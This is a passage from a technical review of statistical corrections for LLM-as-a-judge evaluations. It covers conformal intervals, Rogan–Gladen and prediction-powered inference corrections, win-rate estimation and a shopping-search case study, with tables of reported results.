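On Polaris, a set of image captions, LLaVA-Critic's intervals had a width of 0.68 at almost the same coverage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to two features of Polaris. Each label averages the ratings of several annotators, while the other dataset has one rating per answer, and captioning is a single, well-defined task. Their comparison can't separate the two effects. The choice of judge also matters. On Polaris, Phi-4's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ratings, compared with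 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic.

In the first dataset, interval widths ranged from 2.08 for judging the aesthetics of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. Questions about charts had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.51) but a width of 3.08, which the researchers interpret as the judge being able to rank answers but not score them. Another possible explanation is that human ratings vary more on some tasks, which tends to raise both correlation and width.

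### Combining intervals from several judges

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines intervals from several judges by taking a weighted average of their endpoints. Judges that have agreed more with the others in the past get more weight. If one judge gives 2–4 with a weight of 2 and another gives 3–5 with a weight of 1, the combined interval is 2.33–4.33.

The averaged interval has no guarantee. For example, intervals of 1–2 and 4–5 with equal weights average to 2.5–3.5, which excludes every score that either judge considered likely. Liu therefore calculates one more margin from a separate labelled sample, as in step 3 above. A margin of 0.3 would widen the interval 2.33–4.33 to 2.03–4.63. Adding this margin restores the guarantee for any weights that don't depend on the labels in that sample.

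Liu reserves 10% of each dataset for this step. The reasoning datasets each provide about 20 labels, so with a 90% target the margin is the 19th smallest of 20 values. That margin depends heavily on one or two unusual answers, and most methods had more trouble reaching 90% on the reasoning datasets than on summaries.

Using more judges doesn't necessarily narrow the intervals. When Kumar and colleagues fed the probabilities from all three of their judges into R2CCP, the average width was 3.14, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. They suspect that the weaker judges mostly added noise.

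### Unequal errors and changing data

A system can meet an error guarantee for a whole set of items and still far exceed that error rate on some of them. Suppose it accepts 500 easy pairs with 2% errors and 500 hard pairs with 18% errors. It meets a 10% target overall, but someone who mainly cares about the hard pairs gets almost twice the promised error rate. In Kumar and colleagues' study, all three judges scored the worst answers too high, and coverage for answers that people rated 1 was 88.9%, slightly below the coverage target.

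Separate margins for known groups can reduce this problem. When Kumar and colleagues divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups, the average interval width on easy tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.96, while coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. The guarantee still does not apply to individual answers.

Changes in the data can break the guarantee altogether. Badshah and colleagues chose SCOPE's threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, with a 10% target. These are the resulting error rates:

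| Labelled sample | Test data | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 15.7% | 18.3% | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 14.9% | 18.7% | 20.3% | 17.1% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 7.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three, so its thresholds were too permissive for the others. Thresholds from MT-Bench were safe but rejected many correct judgements on RewardBench.

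Smaller changes did less harm. Jung and colleagues took their labelled sample from one group of chatbots and tested on another, and still met their target in more than 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated the judge's web searches on two datasets three months later. On average, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the error rate stayed below the target. Moving from RewardBench to MT-Bench changes how difficult the judging is, while a new set of chatbots or web pages may leave the difficulty much the same.

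Wrong labels affect the threshold too. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, the share of MT-Bench pairs on which SCOPE accepted the 7B judge's verdict fell from 24.8% to 5.9%. With 10% reversed, it fell to 1.5%. At that rate, even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong 10% of the time, which uses up the entire error allowance. Random labeling mistakes therefore reduce coverage but not safety. Mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators make the threshold too permissive, because when both prefer a confident wrong answer, the judge's error is counted as a success.

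## Studies of corrected pass rates, average scores and win rates

A developer's choice between two chatbots depends on each chatbot's average score. To correct that average, the developer only has to know the judge's average error, and may not need to know which individual answers are good.

How to correct for a judge's errors depends on the format of its judgments. A verdict can wrongly pass a bad answer or fail a good one, so correcting a pass rate requires the rates of both errors. Correcting an average score requires the judge's average error, because each score can be off by any amount. Researchers have used both approaches for win rates.

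### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity (q₀) is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If a share θ of all answers is correct, the judge passes q₁ of those and 1 − q₀ of the rest, so its pass rate is

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

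θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of answers, the true rate of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. In a set of 100 answers, 50 would then be correct. The judge would pass 45 of these and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, which gives the observed 60.

This judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. It passes 36% of answers when 10% are correct and 84% when 90% are correct. It also shrinks the differences between systems. Two systems with true rates of 50% and 80% get pass rates of 60% and 78%, a gap of 18 points instead of 30. The true gap is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. Dividing the measured gap by J restores the true gap, but it also magnifies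 any error in the estimated rates.

### When human labels alone are better

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the judge assesses n answers, and the labelled sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

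For the judge above, with 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate runs from 0.57 to 0.63 and excludes the true rate. In simulations with the same judge, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw interval almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

People have already labelled 200 answers, and those labels alone would give an estimate of the true rate with an interval of ±0.07. Even unlimited judge verdicts would only narrow the judge-based interval to ±0.09, because sensitivity and specificity would still be uncertain.

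The paper calculates when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than using the labels alone. With many labels, unlimited verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 0.85. At that threshold, the judge only matches the labels alone, and only for a system that is right half the time. At 0.9, the judge helps if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to help estimate one model's win rate on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

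In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 combinations of judge and judged model. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Both figures are best cases, because they assume unlimited verdicts and the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample.

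Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as not using it. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would be right that often. A judge's usefulness depends on J, the difference between how often it passes correct answers and how often it passes incorrect ones. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the judge's calls, using a judge in the six favorable cases saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the cases.

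Their other method uses the answering model's own confidence. They divided GPT-5.5's answers into bands by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and had simulated reviewers check those answers. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, whereas simple random sampling would give about 2.8. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only sorts answers into groups. Taking equal numbers from each band raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large bands.

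### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, corrects an average without needing estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's mean over all answers and adds the mean human-minus-judge difference on a labelled sample. Suppose a judge's scores average 4.2 over 5,000 answers. On 200 labelled answers, the judge averages 4.1 and people average 3.5, a difference of −0.6. The corrected average is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6.

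A later version, PPI++, gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human mean on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and returns the human average. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. If both have the same spread and the judge scores an unlimited number of answers, these are the variances relative to using the human labels alone:

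| Correlation between judge and people | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The original method gains nothing from the judge at a correlation of 0.5, which is close to the median rank correlation in Subasic and colleagues' comparison of 17 corrections. With the best weight, 200 labels at that correlation are as informative as 267 labels without the judge.

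The method also works for pass rates, where each label and verdict is 0 or 1. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the best weight is 0.625 and the interval from 200 labels is about ±0.055. This is narrower than the intervals from human labels alone (±0.07) and from the Rogan–Gladen correction (±0.09), so the comparisons in the previous section understate how much a judge can help.

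Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge.

Some developers need the whole distribution of ratings rather than the average. The Rogan–Gladen correction can estimate this if sensitivity and specificity are replaced with a table of how often the judge gives each rating to answers at each true level. A six-level scale requires estimating 30 such rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge that favored the middle of a six-level scale for conference papers. The judge rated 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when the true number was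 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. For "weak reject", where the true number was 300, the correction changed the estimate from 322 to 280, which is hardly closer.

### Fitting a recalibration map first

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, combine prediction-powered inference with a recalibration map:

1. On the labelled sample, use isotonic regression to convert judge scores into expected reference scores. A variant first combines the judge's score with the answer's length.
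2. Apply the map to every answer and take the average.
3. On the labelled sample, calculate the mean difference between the reference scores and the corrected scores, and add it to the average.

Isotonic regression leaves no average error on the data used to fit it, so in the third step the researchers correct each labelled answer with a map fitted without that answer.

They tested the method on five chatbot configurations and 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5 provided the reference scores, so the experiment shows how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not how well it can stand in for people. When a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers was excluded, the map reduced the typical error in a configuration's average score from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, and intervals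 that treated the map as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. Intervals that combined refitting the map on resampled data with the third step contained it about 95% of the time.

The ranking had less room to improve, because raw scores already put two configurations in the right order 90.9% of the time. The map raised this to 91.8%, and the variant with length raised it to 94.4%.

Landesberg and Narayan also check whether a map fitted on one configuration works for another. They collect reference scores for some of the second configuration's answers, recommending 50 to 200, and test whether the average error is zero. Three configurations passed. For the unhelpful one, the map's estimates were 0.31 too high on average. The researchers prefer refitting the map or reporting no average to subtracting the 0.31, because subtraction fixes only the mean.

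### When the labelled sample has a different mix

The same paper compares its method with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The typical error was 0.004 with the map and 0.061 with Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen has to reduce each judge score to a yes or no and then divide by a J of about 0.4. The 0.004 error is smaller than the sampling error of 9,999 votes (0.005), so the researchers presumably measured it against this dataset's own win rate, and the gap between the methods may be smaller on new data.

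The result reversed when the share of wins in the labelled sample differed from that in the test data, which was 51%. The map's estimate was 0.14 too low when the labelled sample had 30% wins and 0.14 too high when it had 70%. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007.

Suppose the judge from the first example is tested on labelled answers, only 25% of which are correct. It passes 45% of the labelled answers, so the mean human-minus-judge difference is −0.20. On new answers, half of which are correct, it passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true value of 0.50. The estimates differ because the judge's average error depends on the share of correct answers, but its sensitivity and specificity don't.

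Sensitivity and specificity can also change for other reasons, such as how hard the items are. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct both the overall result and the results on easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 were above 100%. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the full set passed 95% of an easy subset, the formula would return 108%. A smaller mismatch in error rates could produce a wrong but plausible result, which would be harder to notice.

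### Two ways to estimate a win rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* turns preferences into a yes-or-no problem by choosing one system as the positive class. If that system is Alpaca-13B, a label is 1 when people prefer Alpaca's answer and 0 when they prefer the opponent's. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks Alpaca when people do, and specificity is how often it picks the opponent when people do. The rest of the calculation is the same as for pass rates. Choosing the opponent instead swaps sensitivity and specificity, and the two corrected win rates still sum to 1.

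The two rates differ if the judge favors Alpaca's style more or less than people do. They therefore describe the judge's verdicts on Alpaca and its opponents, and may not hold for another model.

The researchers tested this on six models from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of the pairs. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. This table shows how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order:

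| Judge | Labelled share | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw win rates were biased but usually put the models in the right order. With few labels, the correction added more error from noise than it removed by reducing bias. Some models' true win rates were only about six points apart, so a small error could reverse their order.

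Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes estimating the win probability for each prompt and averaging the results. The judge's signal z can be a direct comparison or the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A labelled sample determines β in

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

With β = 4.26, the value from Sood's data, score differences of 0.2, 0 and −0.1 become win probabilities of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, and the estimated win rate is 0.53. The formula has no intercept, so swapping the two systems swaps their win rates. Human ties count as half a win.

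The difference between two systems' corrected average scores can favor one system while the win rate favors the other. Suppose system A scores 0.05 higher than B on 90% of prompts and 0.6 lower on the other 10%. A's average is 0.015 lower than B's, but A wins on 90% of prompts. The averages are more useful to a developer who worries about rare but severe failures, and the win rate is more useful to one who wants to know which system will usually please users.

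Sood argues that judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring them, based on 480 answers from Landesberg and Narayan's data. The correlation between judge and reference scores was only 0.39, but when the judge gave two answers different scores, the better answer got the higher score 73.6% of the time. This is weak evidence for the argument, because counting ties as half lowers the figure to 64%, close to the 63% that a correlation of 0.39 would imply for two normally distributed scores.

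The judge's results on pairs of answers to the same prompt are also weaker than they look, because most of its correct verdicts involved the deliberately unhelpful configuration. The judge gave equal scores in 23 of 49 pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26. Of those 26, it was right on all 18 that included the unhelpful configuration but on only four of the remaining eight. Estimating the win rate directly still makes sense when the developer wants to know it, since scores don't determine preferences, but it can't make up for an uninformative judge.

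### Sharing a correction between two models

A developer comparing two models can save labels by estimating the judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them for both. The corrected difference is then the raw difference divided by J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, with the final answer removed. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge:

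| Subject | True difference | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Model-specific PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |

In biology, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma looked worse even though it was better. Dividing the raw difference of −0.127 by Qwen's J of 0.38 more than doubled the error. The 95% interval ran from −0.49 to −0.19, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong winner. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the result, with an estimate of −0.218. In engineering, the shared correction gave the right winner but inflated its lead from 1 point to 21.

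Separate labels for each model do not help much if the formula stays the same. In biology, Rogan–Gladen with model-specific error rates gave an interval from −0.64 to +0.53, which is too wide to show which model is better. PPI++ was more stable because its best weight shrinks towards zero as J approaches zero, so it relies on the human labels when the judge is poor. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, so sharing saved no labels here.

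The PPI++ interval in biology, from +0.06 to +0.24, also missed the true difference. For Gemma's biology answers, J was only 0.09 and the best weight would be about 0.08, so the estimate came almost entirely from the human labels. The labelled questions probably happened to favor Gemma.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference between the two values of J. A clear difference is a reason not to share a correction between models, but sharing isn't necessarily safe without one. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Checking J for each model also requires labels for each, which removes much of the intended saving in labels from sharing.

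### A case from search ranking

Divekar and Majumder (2026) used PPI++ in *PRECISE* to choose between two ways of rewriting search queries in an Amazon shopping app in India, where customers often mix Hindi and English. Version 1 translated queries into English and corrected mistakes. Version 2 did the same but kept Indian product terms such as "kurti". They compared the versions on Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant.

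The judge assesses one product at a time, while the measure applies to a whole query. The researchers therefore convert the judge's relevance probabilities into an expected Precision@K for each query. Their formula sums over every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results, but for this measure the answer is simply the average of the K probabilities. They then corrected the judge's results on about 8,400 queries with 100 that people had labelled. These are the estimates for the top four results when partly relevant products count as irrelevant. The company changed the baseline to hide the real values:

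| Estimate | Original queries | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Raw judge | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The judge's uncorrected results slightly favored version 2, but the corrected results favored version 1. In a test with real customers, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%.

This success depends on the choice of figures. The corrected estimates put version 2 ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the top one or two results, and also for the top four when partly relevant products counted as relevant. The human labels alone also favored version 1, by a wider margin. The customer test also compared slightly different systems, because version 2 had an extra rule-based correction by then.

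On a public shopping dataset, with 30 labelled queries and 3,000 unlabelled ones, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge reduced the standard error from 4.5 to 3.7 percentage points, about as much as labelling another 14 queries would have.
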